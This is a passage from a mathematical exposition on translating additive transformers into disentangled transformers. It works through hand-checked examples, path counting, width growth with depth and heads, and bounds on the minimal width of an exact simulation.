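which is the claim for layer ℓ. In this last line, the additions of the residual stream have become part of a matrix product.

At the top layer, the output of the additive model is

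h^(L) W_Oᵀ = h̃^(L) (Z^(L))ᵀ W_Oᵀ = h̃^(L) (W_O Z^(L))ᵀ = h̃^(L) W̃_Oᵀ

which is the output of the disentangled model. ∎

The proof never inverts a matrix and places no condition on d, so the translation is exact even if the additive model is too narrow to keep its heads' outputs separate and its embeddings coincide.

*Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (2025) cites this direction when it treats a disentangled model as a reasonable proxy for a standard one. It describes the translation as "specializing attention to implement feature concatenation", but that phrase better fits the reverse construction, where the value matrices of an additive model must emulate concatenation. In this direction, the architecture already concatenates features, so the translation only requires choosing the score matrices and the output matrix.

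### A model small enough to check by hand

Take two tokens, a and b, two positions, and an additive model of width 2 with one layer and one head. Its token embeddings are (1,0) for a and (0,1) for b, and its position embeddings are (1,1) for position 1 and (1,0) for position 2. The other weights are:

- Q has ln 3 in its upper left corner and zeros elsewhere, and K is the identity.
- V has rows (0,2) and (1,0), so it turns a vector (x, y) into (2y, x).
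- W_O is the single row (1, −1), so the output at each position is one number.

On the input a b, the additive stream starts as (2,1) at position 1 and (1,1) at position 2. Position 1 attends only to itself, so its head applies V to (2,1), which gives (2,2). Adding this to the stream gives (4,3), and the output is 1.

Position 2 has scores of 2 ln 3 for position 1 and ln 3 for itself. Their exponentials are 9 and 3, so the weights are 3/4 and 1/4. The head gathers (7/4, 1), and V turns this into (2, 7/4). The new stream is (3, 11/4), and the output is 1/4.

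For the disentangled model, the first read-out matrix Z^(0) has the four embeddings as its columns. Its rows are (1,0,1,1) and (0,1,1,0). Applying V to each column gives VZ^(0), with rows (0,2,2,0) and (1,0,1,1). The score matrix is ln 3 times

| | a | b | position 1 | position 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **a** | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **b** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **position 1** | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **position 2** | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

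and the output matrix, W_O [Z^(0), VZ^(0)], is the row

W̃_O = (1, −1, 0, 1, −1, 2, 1, −1)

The disentangled stream for a b starts as (1,0,1,0) and (0,1,0,1). At position 2 the score matrix again gives 2 ln 3 and ln 3, and hence the weights 3/4 and 1/4. After the layer, the stream at that position is

(0, 1, 0, 1, ¾, ¼, ¾, ¼)

Multiplying by W̃_O gives −1 + 1 − ¾ + ½ + ¾ − ¼ = ¼, as before. At position 1 the stream is (1,0,1,0,1,0,1,0), and the output is 1 − 1 + 1 = 1.

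There are only four possible inputs, and both models give these results:

| Input | Weights at position 2 | Output at position 1 | Output at position 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a a | ½, ½ | 1 | 1 |
| a b | ¾, ¼ | 1 | ¼ |
| b a | 1/10, 9/10 | 2 | ½ |
| b b | ½, ½ | 2 | 2 |

The example also shows that the misprint in Ã matters. With V in place of K, both scores at position 2 for the input a b become ln 3, so both weights become ½ and the output is ½ instead of ¼.

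### What survives the translation

The two models have equal attention scores at every layer, so their attention patterns are identical. For example, a head that attends to the previous token in the additive model also does so in the disentangled one.

Experiments that switch off heads also carry over. Deleting one head's contribution from the additive stream corresponds to setting that head's appended block to zero. The relation h = h̃Zᵀ still holds after both changes, and the induction step requires only this relation, so all later layers agree.

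The disentangled stream keeps separate the contributions that the additive stream sums, but this separation does not affect the translated model's output, because every score matrix and the output matrix act on the stream through Z, which sums them. In the small example, token a and position 2 have the same embedding, (1,0). The disentangled stream gives them separate coordinates, but the first and fourth rows of Ã are equal, as are its first and fourth columns, and W̃_O has equal entries in the corresponding places.

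The translation also leaves the weights hard to read. In the small example, all four blocks of Ã are nonzero, whereas the disentangled models that Nichani and colleagues trained directly had one large block in each score matrix. Huang and colleagues therefore treat the exact translation as a first step, then remove every part of the program that has little effect on the predictions. They count the result as faithful if its predictions match the original model's on at least 90% of inputs. The pruning often produced a faithful program for small models that could handle longer sequences than they had seen in training, and generally failed to for models that could not. Attention-only models of both kinds have an exact disentangled translation, so having one is not by itself evidence that a model runs a simple algorithm.

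### What remains of the width

The disentangled model has no dimension of size d. The additive model's width d only limits the rank of the disentangled model's matrices, where rank is the number of linearly independent rows. Z^(ℓ) has d rows, so its rank is at most d. Every Ã and W̃_O has Z as a factor, so their ranks are also at most d. If the heads are narrower than the stream, the rank of Ã is at most the head size. In the small example, Q and the 4 by 4 score matrix both have rank 1.

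Translating an additive model with S = 10, T = 20, d = 30 and two layers of one head each gives a second-layer score matrix that is 60 by 60 but has rank at most 30. In a disentangled model that does not come from such a translation, this matrix can have rank 60.

Even if every matrix in a set of disentangled weights has low rank, the set may not be the translation of a narrow additive model, because all the heads in a layer read through the same Z. For example, a layer could have two heads, where the first head's score matrix has a 1 in entry (1,1) and zeros elsewhere, and the second's has a 1 in entry (2,2) and zeros elsewhere. Both matrices have rank 1. If they came from an additive model of width 1, Z^(0) would be a single row z, and both would be multiples of zᵀz. They are not multiples of the same matrix, so the additive model must have width at least 2.

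The rank also gives only a lower bound on the original width. If we add 98 coordinates to the small additive model and set every weight that touches them to zero, its width becomes 100, but Z only gains rows of zeros, and Ã and W̃_O stay the same. Huang and colleagues report something similar for trained models. They extracted programs from two transformers that find the most frequent token in a sequence, one of which handles only two kinds of token. That one had a stream of 16 dimensions and the other had 256, but their simplified programs had the same structure.

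### Different additive models with the same translation

A change of basis also disappears in translation. If an invertible matrix R replaces the stream h by hR, with the same weight changes as before, the read-out matrix becomes RᵀZ at every layer, and the new score matrix is

Ã′ = (ZᵀR)(R⁻¹Q)(Kᵀ(R⁻¹)ᵀ)(RᵀZ) = ZᵀQKᵀZ = Ã

The output matrix is unchanged for the same reason. Additive models that differ only in their choice of basis therefore all translate to the same disentangled model, with identical weights.

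The same is true of changes inside a head that leave QKᵀ unchanged. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, point out that these changes can alter the angles between query vectors, and conclude that such angles are properties of the parameterization rather than of the model. *On a group of invariances in a class of functions* (2026) makes the corresponding point about heads that split the value matrix into a value projection and an output projection, where only the product of the two can be identified from what the head writes. A disentangled model contains only the products, so it has none of this freedom.

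The function does not uniquely determine the disentangled weights. The token half and the position half of each input vector each sum to 1, so in the small example, adding 1 to the first two entries of W̃_O and subtracting 1 from the next two leaves every output unchanged. The score matrices can also change without affecting the function, because a softmax stays the same when all the scores in a row shift by the same amount. By the standard that Yao and colleagues propose, a single entry of W̃_O is not a property of the function either, though it no longer depends on an arbitrary basis.

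### The round trip

Translating an additive model into a disentangled one and back does not return the original. The earlier example of an additive model has S = 10, T = 20 and d = 30, as in Nichani and colleagues' experiment with a standard transformer, but omits the MLP. Its disentangled stream grows from 30 coordinates to 60 and then to 120, so the construction with reserved coordinates gives an additive model of width 120 instead of 30.

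The new additive model has the same attention patterns and outputs as the original, but its stream is four times as wide. If the output is a vector of 10 scores, the original has 6,600 weights, counting embeddings and square Q, K and V matrices. The disentangled model has 5,700, and the new additive model has 91,200, nearly all of them zero. The conversion back to an additive model causes this growth because it reserves a coordinate for everything in the disentangled stream, regardless of the rank of the matrices that read it. Only 30 coordinates are needed for this function, since the original model computes it with 30.

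A second round trip adds nothing. In the model of width 120, the embeddings and value matrices only put vectors in their assigned places, so its read-out matrices are identities with zeros below them:

Z^(0) = [I_30; 0], Z^(1) = [I_60; 0], Z^(2) = I_120

(The semicolon means that the zeros go below.) Substituting these into the formulas for Ã and W̃_O gives the disentangled model's own matrices. The same calculation works for any number of layers and heads, so converting a disentangled model to an additive one and back always recovers exactly the same weights, while converting an additive model to a disentangled one and back usually produces a different, wider model.

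## How the width grows with depth and heads, and what fills it

In the round trip, two layers with one head each were enough to widen the stream from 30 coordinates to 120. Since each head appends an average of the whole stream, every layer multiplies the width by one plus its number of heads:

d_ℓ = (1 + m_ℓ)·d_(ℓ−1)

Starting from d_0 = S + T, this gives the final width:

d_L = (S + T)·(1 + m_1)·(1 + m_2)·…·(1 + m_L)

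If every layer has m heads, the width after L layers is (S + T)·(1 + m)^L. With one head per layer, each layer doubles the width. The model in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* has one head per layer and starts with 2n coordinates for a graph of n nodes, so its width after layer ℓ is 2^(ℓ+1)·n.

The same number of heads produces a wider stream when the heads are in different layers. Twelve heads in a single layer multiply the width by 13. Six layers of two heads multiply it by 3^6 = 729, and twelve layers of one head by 2^12 = 4,096. To see why, compare a layer of a + b heads, which multiplies the width by 1 + a + b, with a layer of a heads followed by a layer of b heads:

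(1 + a)(1 + b) = 1 + a + b + ab

The additional ab copies arise because each of the b later heads copies what the a earlier heads appended. Heads in the same layer cannot copy each other's output because they all take the stream from before the layer as input.

The order of the layers affects the total number of entries in the score matrices but not the final width. With seven input coordinates, an eight-head layer followed by a one-head layer gives widths of 7, 63 and 126, and the score matrices have 4,361 entries. If the one-head layer comes first, the widths are 7, 14 and 126, and the score matrices have 1,617 entries.

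### One block for each path

Write X for the input matrix, whose T rows are the one-hot vectors of the tokens and positions, and take two layers with one head each. Let P₁ and P₂ be the attention patterns of the two heads. (The position embeddings P of the additive model do not appear in this section.) After the first layer the stream is [X, P₁X]. The second head averages this entire stream, so it appends [P₂X, P₂P₁X], and the result is

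[X, P₁X, P₂X, P₂P₁X]

Each of the four blocks is a copy of the input averaged by a different sequence of heads. The first head's pattern is next to X in the product P₂P₁X because that head acts first.

In a deeper model, each block corresponds to a path through the layers. At each layer, a path either passes through unchanged or goes through one of the heads. Layer ℓ has m_ℓ heads, so it offers 1 + m_ℓ options and multiplies the width by that factor. The correspondence holds by induction. A layer keeps every existing block, which extends each path by a pass-through. Each head also appends a copy of every existing block, multiplied on the left by that head's attention pattern, which extends each path through that head.

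The path also determines where its block is. Let c_ℓ be 0 if the path passes through layer ℓ and i if it goes through head i. The number of coordinates before the block is

(S + T)·[c_1 + c_2(1 + m_1) + c_3(1 + m_1)(1 + m_2) + …]

For example, with seven input coordinates and two heads in each layer, the path through head 2 of the first layer and head 1 of the second has c_1 = 2 and c_2 = 1. So 7·(2 + 3) = 35 coordinates come before its block, which occupies coordinates 36–42.

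An additive transformer has the same paths, but it sums their contributions. Elhage and colleagues make them visible by writing the model as a product with one factor per layer and multiplying it out, which they call path expansion. For the two-layer, one-head model, with V₁ and V₂ for the value matrices and Z for [E, P], the final additive stream is

XZᵀ + P₁X(V₁Z)ᵀ + P₂X(V₂Z)ᵀ + P₂P₁X(V₂V₁Z)ᵀ

The disentangled stream holds the left-hand factors of these four terms, X to P₂P₁X, in separate blocks. The right-hand factors are the blocks of the read-out matrix Z^(2) from the previous section.

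Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021), in *Attention is not all you need*, give the general form of this sum. They treat the skip connection as a head 0 whose pattern and weights are identity matrices. In a model with L layers of m heads, the number of paths through exactly n heads is the number of ways to choose n of the L layers, times m^n. Summing over n from 0 to L gives (1 + m)^L, by the binomial theorem. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* gets the same number by counting products of weight matrices in an additive model, with at most one head from each layer. *Dissecting the Interplay of Attention Paths in a Statistical Mechanics Theory* (2024) counts only paths with a head in every layer, so its expanded input has m^L copies instead of (1 + m)^L.

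Elhage and colleagues call the combination of two or more heads in successive steps of a path a virtual attention head. They point out that the number of ordinary heads grows linearly with the number of layers, the number of virtual heads made of two heads quadratically, and the number made of three cubically. In a model with 12 layers of 12 heads, the paths divide up as follows:

| Heads on the path | Number of paths |
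|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 144 |
| 2 | 9,504 |
| 3 | 380,160 |
| 11 | about 8.9 × 10^12 |
| 12 | about 8.9 × 10^12 |

About 77% of the paths pass through 11 or 12 heads, so most of the stream consists of inputs that many heads have averaged in sequence.

Many of these blocks may contain little information. Dong and colleagues prove that, for small enough weights, the output of attention without skip connections or MLPs converges very quickly to a matrix with identical rows as layers are added. They infer that networks with skip connections depend mostly on short paths and behave like ensembles of shallow networks. Their convergence rate does not carry over directly to a disentangled transformer, because it relies on the attention patterns becoming more uniform as the rows of the input become more alike. A disentangled stream always retains X, so later heads can compute sharp patterns from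 it.

Repeated averaging can still erase most of the differences between positions. If every head has Ã = 0, each position attends equally to itself and all earlier positions. After one such head, a quarter of position 4's weight is on position 1. This share rises to 25/48 (about 0.52) on a path through two heads and about 0.9993 on a path through twelve, because position 1 attends only to itself and weight that reaches it stays there. The block for the twelve-head path is thus nearly a copy of the first token's input at each of the first four positions. If all twelve heads instead attend only to the previous token, the same block holds, at each position after the twelfth, an exact copy of the input from twelve positions earlier. How much a long path contributes therefore depends on its attention patterns as well as its length.

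### Tracing a block back to its source positions

Row i of X consists of onehot(s_i) and onehot(i). Stacked on top of one another, the position vectors form the T by T identity matrix. The position half of X is therefore I_T, and the position half of any block is the product of the attention patterns along its path:

P₂P₁·[tokens, I_T] = [P₂P₁·tokens, P₂P₁]

At position i, entry j of this half is the share of position i's average that came from position j along that path. The shares at each position sum to 1 because, as Dong and colleagues note, the product of matrices whose rows sum to 1 also has rows that sum to 1. Each entry of the token half is the sum of the shares of all positions that hold that token.

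The c a b a example can check this. For very large β₁ and β₂, the patterns and their product have these rows:

| Position | P₁ | P₂ | P₂P₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (token c) | (1,0,0,0) | (1,0,0,0) | (1,0,0,0) |
| 2 (token a) | (1,0,0,0) | (½,½,0,0) | (1,0,0,0) |
| 3 (token b) | (0,1,0,0) | (⅓,⅓,⅓,0) | (⅔,⅓,0,0) |
| 4 (token a) | (¼,¼,¼,¼) | (0,0,1,0) | (0,1,0,0) |

At position 4, the rows of P₁, P₂ and P₂P₁ are (¼,¼,¼,¼), (0,0,1,0) and (0,1,0,0). These are the position halves of the last three blocks in the earlier table of the final stream.

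Position 3 shows how routes combine. Its token b matches none of the stored tokens, so the second head averages positions 1, 2 and 3. Positions 1 and 2 both stored the input of position 1, and position 3 stored the input of position 2, so position 1 gets a share of 2/3 and position 2 gets 1/3. Position 1 holds c and position 2 holds a, so the token half should be 1/3 a and 2/3 c. Averaging the stored tokens c, c and a gives the same result.

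P₂P₁ is also the pattern that Elhage and colleagues assign to the virtual attention head formed by these two heads. They suggest such composition as one reason they often see heads that attend to the previous token but none that attend two tokens back, because two previous-token heads together already do the latter. A researcher has to multiply the recorded patterns to get this product from an additive model, while a disentangled model computes it as it runs and leaves it in known coordinates.

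This reading depends on the one-hot positions in the input. *Transformers Learn Latent Mixture Models In-Context via Mirror Descent* uses a variant whose input has only the S token coordinates. Instead, each head appends d_R extra coordinates, in which it averages vectors that depend on the distance between two positions. If these vectors are one-hot, as in the first layer of the paper's construction, the extra coordinates record how much attention went to each distance. The width follows the recurrence

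d_ℓ = d_(ℓ−1) + m_ℓ·(d_(ℓ−1) + d_R)

Adding d_R to both sides turns this into the earlier rule for d_ℓ + d_R, so the final width is (S + d_R)·(1 + m_1)·…·(1 + m_L) − d_R. The paper's three-layer construction, with one head per layer, has a final width of 8S + 7d_R. The width still grows exponentially with depth, but it does not depend on sequence length.

The entries are shares only because softmax weights are positive and sum to 1. The graph connectivity model replaces softmax with ReLU, which sets negative scores to zero and leaves the others as they are, and divides the scores by n. Its input is [I, A], where A is the adjacency matrix of a graph in which every node also has an edge to itself. If the first score matrix is the identity, the scores are I + A², and the stream after one layer is

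[I, A, (I + A²)/n, (A + A³)/n]

The entries of A³ count the three-step walks between two nodes. The blocks still show which nodes have reached which others, but as scaled walk counts instead of proportions. One layer connects nodes up to three steps apart. The next layer multiplies a stream that contains A³ by its own transpose and then by itself, which triples the distance to nine. The paper proves that L layers are enough to decide connectivity in every graph where connected nodes are at most 3^L steps apart.

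### From shares to effects on the output

A large share does not imply a large effect. The output matrix W̃_O has one group of columns for each path, which can be written W̃_path. If x_j is the input vector of position j, the output at position i is the sum over all paths and all positions j of

(P_path)_ij · W̃_path x_j

The first factor is the share that the block records. The second factor depends on the weights that read the block and can be zero or negative.

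This happens in the small model from the previous section, which has two tokens, one layer and one head. On the input a b, the head at position 2 puts weight 3/4 on position 1 and 1/4 on position 2. The columns of W̃_O that multiply the head's block are (−1, 2, 1, −1). Position 1 holds a, whose input (1,0,1,0) gives −1 + 1 = 0. Position 2 holds b, whose input (0,1,0,1) gives 2 − 1 = 1. The path that bypasses the head contributes −1 + 1 = 0. The entire output of 1/4 therefore comes from position 2 through the head, although position 1 received three times as much attention.

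Elhage and colleagues correct for something similar in additive models by plotting *value-weighted* attention patterns, which multiply each attention weight by the length of the value vector at the source position. They explain that heads sometimes attend to certain tokens by default when nothing matches, and that the value vectors there are small. A plot of the raw weights would make these tokens look important.

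Even an exact list of contributions omits a token's influence on where a head attends. In the c a b a example, W̃_O reads only the token half of the block P₂X, in which position 2 has a share of zero at position 4. But changing the token at position 2 from a to c changes the output. On c c b a, position 3 has stored c instead of a, so it no longer matches the a at position 4. The only partial match left is position 4 itself, whose stored average is one quarter a. As β₂ grows, the second head puts all its weight there, and the model outputs a instead of b. Position 2 determined which position the head selected without contributing to the average that W̃_O read, which is an instance of K-composition. The position half of a block cannot show this effect, because it records only the attention patterns after the softmax, not what produced them.

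The model's function also doesn't determine how the output is divided among paths, because the token half of every block sums to 1. In the small model, adding 1 to the first two entries of W̃_O and subtracting 1 from the fifth and sixth leaves the output for a b at 1/4. That 1/4 is now the sum of 1 from the path that bypasses the head, −3/4 from position 1 through the head, and 0 from position 2 through the head. If the disentangled model is a translation of an additive one, the additive weights fix a particular division.

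One can measure how much a group of paths matters by removing it. Elhage and colleagues did this for a two-layer attention-only model. They froze its attention patterns and reran it with the head outputs replaced so that no path could go through more than a chosen number of heads. They note that running the expanded model directly would be very slow and get exponentially worse with depth. Allowing paths through two heads reduced the loss only slightly, though they expect virtual heads to matter more in larger models. In the translated disentangled model, the same experiment only requires setting the columns of W̃_O for the relevant paths to zero. This leaves the score matrices, and therefore the attention patterns, unchanged.

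### Exponential growth comes from copying whole streams

Concatenation alone does not make the width grow exponentially. The growth occurs because a head without a value matrix must append everything it has gathered. Suppose instead that each head first projects what it has gathered to a fixed number of dimensions, d_v. Each head then adds d_v coordinates however wide the stream has become, and the final width is

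d_L = d_0 + (m_1 + … + m_L)·d_v

With the usual head size d_v = d/m, the m heads in each layer together add d coordinates to the stream. If the stream also starts with d coordinates, its width after L layers is (L + 1)·d.

A concatenating model of this kind can still reproduce an additive transformer exactly. Split the value matrix of each additive head into V_i = O_i U_i, where U_i projects to d_v dimensions and O_i writes the result back to the stream. Let the concatenating model start from the same embeddings as the additive one. The read-out matrices are then

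Z^(0) = I

Z^(ℓ) = [Z^(ℓ−1), O_1, …, O_m]

The score matrices have the same form as before, (Z^(ℓ−1))ᵀ Q_i K_iᵀ Z^(ℓ−1), and each head projects with U_i Z^(ℓ−1). Suppose Z^(ℓ−1) recovers the additive stream h before the layer. Then the two models have the same scores, so head i has the same attention pattern P_i in both, and in the disentangled model it appends P_i h U_iᵀ. The new read-out matrix multiplies this by O_iᵀ, which gives P_i h V_iᵀ, the head's contribution to the additive stream. By induction, the two models agree at every layer.

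The narrower stream keeps each head's output in its own d_v coordinates, but those coordinates contain the sum of everything that reached the head along every path through the earlier layers. In the last layer of a model with 12 layers of 12 heads, each head combines 13^11 paths, or about 1.8 × 10^12. One can still read off what a particular head wrote, but no longer which positions the information came from or which earlier heads it passed through.

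A value matrix reduces the growth only if it is narrow. Varre and colleagues include value matrices in their general definition of a disentangled transformer, but these are square and as wide as the stream, so the width grows by the same product as before. In the two-layer model they analyse, the first layer has m heads that each write d coordinates, which makes the stream (m + 1)·d wide. The second layer has a fixed value matrix that keeps only the block with the original embeddings. They do not append the result to the stream, so the final width is d. In the notation above, the model keeps only P₂X, which is also the only block that W̃_O reads in the c a b a example.

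The c a b a model could be much smaller with narrow heads. The first head only needs to store the previous token, and the second only needs to copy the token at the matching position. With d_v = 3, the stream would have 7 + 3 + 3 = 13 coordinates instead of 28.

The residual stream in Friedman and colleagues' Transformer Programs also grows linearly in width. It begins with two variables, the token and the position, and each head appends one more. Each variable takes k coordinates, so the final width is (2 + LH)·k, where H is the number of heads per layer. This matches the linear rule with d_0 = 2k and d_v = k, because each head copies only one variable.

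### The rules compared

The table shows the final width under each rule, but the units differ. A block has S + T coordinates, d is the width of the corresponding additive stream, and a variable has k coordinates.

| Layers and heads | Disentangled, no value matrices | Concatenating, with m·d_v = d | Transformer Program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers, 1 head each | 4 blocks | 3d | 4 variables |
| 4 layers, 4 heads each | 625 blocks | 5d | 18 variables |
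| 12 layers, 12 heads each | about 2.3 × 10^13 blocks | 13d | 146 variables |

Even with only 10 tokens and 20 positions, the disentangled stream in the last row would need about 7 × 10^14 numbers for each position, or 1.4 petabytes at two bytes per number. Reducing the number of heads does not help enough in a deep model. GPT-3 has 96 layers, and with a single head in each, the disentangled version would still have 2^96 blocks, or about 8 × 10^28.

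Experiments with the architecture therefore use shallow models. Nichani and colleagues trained two-layer models. The graph connectivity paper trained a two-layer model on graphs with 24 nodes and a three-layer model on graphs with 64 nodes. The paper's formula gives these models final widths of 192 and 1,024.

For small models, the number of weights can even favour the disentangled version. If every layer has m heads, its score matrices have

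(S + T)²·((1 + m)^(2L) − 1)/(m + 2)

entries in total, and W̃_O has one row of d_L entries for each output score. Take S = 10, T = 20, one head per layer and 10 output scores, and compare this with an additive model of width d = 30 and with a concatenating model that starts from the one-hot vectors and has value matrices with d_v = 30:

| Layers | Additive, d = 30 | Disentangled, no value matrices | Concatenating, d_v = 30 |
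|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6,600 | 5,700 | 8,100 |
| 3 | 9,300 | 21,300 | 19,200 |
| 4 | 12,000 | 81,300 | 37,500 |

Of the two-layer disentangled model's 5,700 weights, 900 are in the first score matrix, 3,600 in the second and 1,200 in the output matrix. This model has fewer weights than the additive one because it needs no embeddings or value matrices and has one score matrix per head instead of separate query and key matrices. With three or more layers, the score matrices add more weights than this saves, because each has four times as many entries as the one before. The model with value matrices is narrower than the disentangled one at every depth shown, but at two layers its value matrices add more weights than its narrower stream saves.

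Most of the 5,700 weights are unnecessary for the task that Nichani and colleagues study. If each token depends on the one before it, their Construction 1 has only 38 non-zero entries: 18 that link positions to their parents, 10 that compare tokens and 10 that select the output. In their proof about training, they train only one block of each score matrix and fix all other weights. The two blocks are 20 by 20 and 10 by 10. The causal mask makes the entries above the larger block's diagonal irrelevant, which leaves 210 weights in that block and 310 in all.

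## How much width the additive simulation needs

The theorem shows that an additive model of width d_L can reproduce a disentangled one, but it does not show that d_L is the smallest such width. With S = 10, T = 20 and two layers of one head each, d_L is 120, but many of those coordinates hold unused copies or values that can be computed from other coordinates. The definitions of the two architectures imply three ways to narrow the additive model while keeping the simulation exact, though these are not part of the published theorem.

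### Writing the answer directly

After the last layer, only the output matrix reads the stream. Split it into one group of d_(L−1) columns for the old stream and one for each of the last layer's m heads, W̃_O = [W̃_0, W̃_1, …, W̃_m]. If h̃ is the disentangled stream before the last layer and P_i is the attention pattern of head i, the output is

h̃W̃_0ᵀ + Σ_i P_i h̃W̃_iᵀ

Every term has only d_out coordinates, where d_out is the length of the output vector. The additive model therefore has no need to store the last layer's copies of the stream. It can reserve d_out coordinates for the answer and let W̃_i serve as the part of the value matrix that writes to them. The output matrix then becomes [W̃_0, I], and the width is

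d_(L−1) + d_out

With d_out = 10, the required width is 60 + 10 = 70. In the c a b a example, the second head gathers the 14 coordinates of position 3, keeps the first three, (0,1,0), and adds them to coordinates 15–17. The stream has 17 coordinates instead of 28.

In the two-layer model of Varre and colleagues, the second head's output replaces the stream instead of extending it. They note that this corresponds to a standard transformer without a residual connection in that layer. The answer can therefore reuse coordinates that held something else.

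Even with the residual connection, the additive model often needs no separate coordinates for the answer. If W̃_0 has rank d_out, the model can use it as the output matrix and choose each value matrix V_i so that W̃_0V_i = W̃_i. The heads then add their outputs to coordinates already in use, but the output matrix still produces the correct sum, so a width of d_(L−1) is enough. Construction 1 does not meet the rank condition, because its W̃_0 is zero.

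Writing the answer directly removes one factor, 1 + m_L, from the product formula for the width. This halves or nearly halves the stream's width in a model with one head per layer, but a model with 12 layers of 12 heads would still need 13^11 blocks.

### Dropping redundant coordinates

The token half and the position half of every block each sum to 1. A stream of N blocks has 2N halves, and because their sums are equal, their coordinates satisfy 2N − 1 independent linear equations. The additive model can therefore store one half in full and omit the last coordinate of each of the others. A later matrix can recover an omitted coordinate by summing the full half, which gives 1, and subtracting the stored coordinates of the shortened half. For example, the token half (½, ¼, ¼) in the second block of c a b a can be stored as (½, ¼), because the last entry is 1 − ½ − ¼. The final stream has four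 blocks, so this saves seven coordinates and reduces the width from 120 to 113.

More generally, the additive stream only has to distinguish vectors in the linear span of those that can occur. Let r be the dimension of the span of all final streams, over all inputs and positions. The construction in an earlier section stores the concatenated stream h̃ as h̃M, where the rows of M must be linearly independent. But M only needs to be injective on this span and on the spans at earlier layers, padded with zeros. Those spans have dimension at most r, since the earlier streams are the first coordinates of the final one. A random M with r columns meets these conditions with probability 1, so width r suffices.

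Some models have a much smaller span than the sums alone imply. In Construction 1, the first layer's scores depend only on positions, so its attention pattern P₁ is the same for every input. The position half of P₁X is then a linear function of the position half of X, and the position half of P₂P₁X is the same function of the position half of P₂X. Each relation removes another T − 1 = 19 dimensions, so the span has at most 75.

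If a disentangled model outputs its entire final stream, an additive model needs width at least r to simulate it, because the disentangled model's outputs span r dimensions and the outputs of an additive model of width d span at most d. The theorem's width is therefore close to the minimum when outputs can be as wide as the stream, but in most applications d_out is far smaller than the stream's width.

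### Storing only what later layers read

Which coordinates matter can be worked out backwards from the output. A coordinate matters if W̃_O reads it, if a later score matrix reads it, or if a later head copies it into a coordinate that matters. In Construction 1, this leaves four groups:

- the T coordinates of the current position, which the first score matrix reads;
- the S coordinates of the current token, which the second score matrix reads as the query and which both heads copy;
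- the S coordinates of the stored parent token, which the second score matrix reads as the key;
- the S coordinates of the answer.

The total width is 3S + T, or 50 for S = 10 and T = 20. For c a b a, it is 13, the same width that a concatenating model with narrow heads needed.

The construction that Nichani and colleagues give for tokens with k parents can be trimmed in the same way. It has k heads in the first layer and one in the second, so its disentangled stream has 2(k + 1)(S + T) coordinates. The simulation needs to keep only the position, the current token, the k stored tokens and the answer, which take (k + 2)S + T coordinates. For k = 2, this reduces the width from 180 to 60.

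Position T has no parent and is no other position's parent, so its coordinate is unnecessary. The entries of the stored token sum to 1, as do those of the answer, so one entry of each is redundant. Combining the reductions lets Construction 1 fit into 3S + T − 3 coordinates.

| Width of the additive model | S = 10, T = 20 | c a b a |
|---|---|---|
| Theorem | 120 | 28 |
| Redundant coordinates dropped | 113 | 21 |
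| Answer written directly | 70 | 17 |
| Both of these | 67 | 14 |
| Only what Construction 1 reads | 50 | 13 |
| All reductions, Construction 1 | 47 | 10 |

The first four rows hold for every disentangled model with two single-head layers and outputs of length S. The last two depend on the weights. If every matrix in a model reads every coordinate, storing only the coordinates that are read does not reduce the width.

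Trained models can come close to the favourable case. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* trained an additive two-layer model with 32 tokens and 32 positions. Only four 64-dimensional subspaces of its stream are ever active, and their total of 256 dimensions equals d_L. But a single block dominates each of the two score matrices and the output matrix, and these three blocks are the ones Construction 1 uses. Storing only what they read would take 3·32 + 32 = 128 dimensions, though the simulation would no longer be exact because the other blocks contain some noise from initialization and training.

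### What cannot be saved if the matrices must match

Suppose the translation of the additive model must have exactly the score matrices of a given disentangled model, so that ZᵀQKᵀZ = Ã, where Z is the read-out matrix before the layer. A translated matrix has rank at most d, so the width d must be at least the rank of Ã. In the last layer, that rank can be as high as d_(L−1), which is 60 in the running example.

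The additive simulation can need more width than the rank of Ã. If Zv = 0 for a vector v, then Ãv and Ãᵀv are both zero, so the width must be at least the rank of [Ã, Ãᵀ], the matrix with Ã and its transpose side by side. For example, a 2 by 2 score matrix with a single 1 in the upper right corner has rank 1 but needs width 2. At width 1, Z is a single row z, and the simulation can only produce multiples of the symmetric matrix zᵀz, whereas this score matrix is not symmetric.

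For many disentangled models, the lower and upper bounds on the width are equal. If the last layer has an invertible score matrix and W̃_0 has rank d_out, the width must be at least d_(L−1), and the construction that writes the answer over the old contents uses exactly that width.

A similar argument shows that Construction 1 can hardly go below a width of 50 with its matrices intact. Take the case where each position before the last has the position just before it as its parent. An additive model with these matrices uses 3S + T directions in its stream: the position embeddings, the token embeddings, the images of the token embeddings under the first value matrix, and their images under the second. Suppose some weighted sum of these directions is zero.

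1. The output matrix sends the images under the second value matrix to the S one-hot vectors and everything else to zero, so their weights in the sum are zero.
2. The second score matrix pairs each token embedding only with its own image under the first value matrix, so the weights of both are zero.
3. The first score matrix pairs every position except the last with a neighbour, so only position T can have a non-zero weight.

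At most one direction is redundant, so the width must be at least 3S + T − 1 = 49. Setting the embedding of position T to zero achieves this minimum.

### Why a model that only matches outputs can be narrower

The table includes a width of 47, which is below this minimum. The 47-coordinate model has the same scores as Construction 1 on every input, but its translation has a different second score matrix. The difference between the two matrices never affects the scores, because the halves of a block always sum to 1.

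Different scores can produce the same attention pattern. Adding a constant to a whole row of scores does not change the softmax, and the causal mask removes every score that a position gives to a later one, which is 190 of the 400 scores when T = 20. For example, a first-layer score matrix can have a position block with 1s above the diagonal and zeros everywhere else. Its rank is 19, but the mask removes all the 1s, so the head averages over all visible positions, as it would with Ã = 0.

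Two models can also compute the same function with unrelated attention patterns. In the earlier example of outputting the current token, a disentangled model can use any score matrices, including an invertible 60 by 60 matrix in its second layer. An additive model with the same score matrices would need width 60. But an additive model of width 10 can do the task by embedding each token as its one-hot vector and setting all its value matrices to zero.

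Even if an additive model only has to match outputs, the definitions require its width d to be at least the dimension of the space that the outputs span. For Construction 1 this dimension is S, because the first position outputs its own token. In the running example, the smallest width at which an additive model can compute the construction's function exactly is therefore between 10 and 47.

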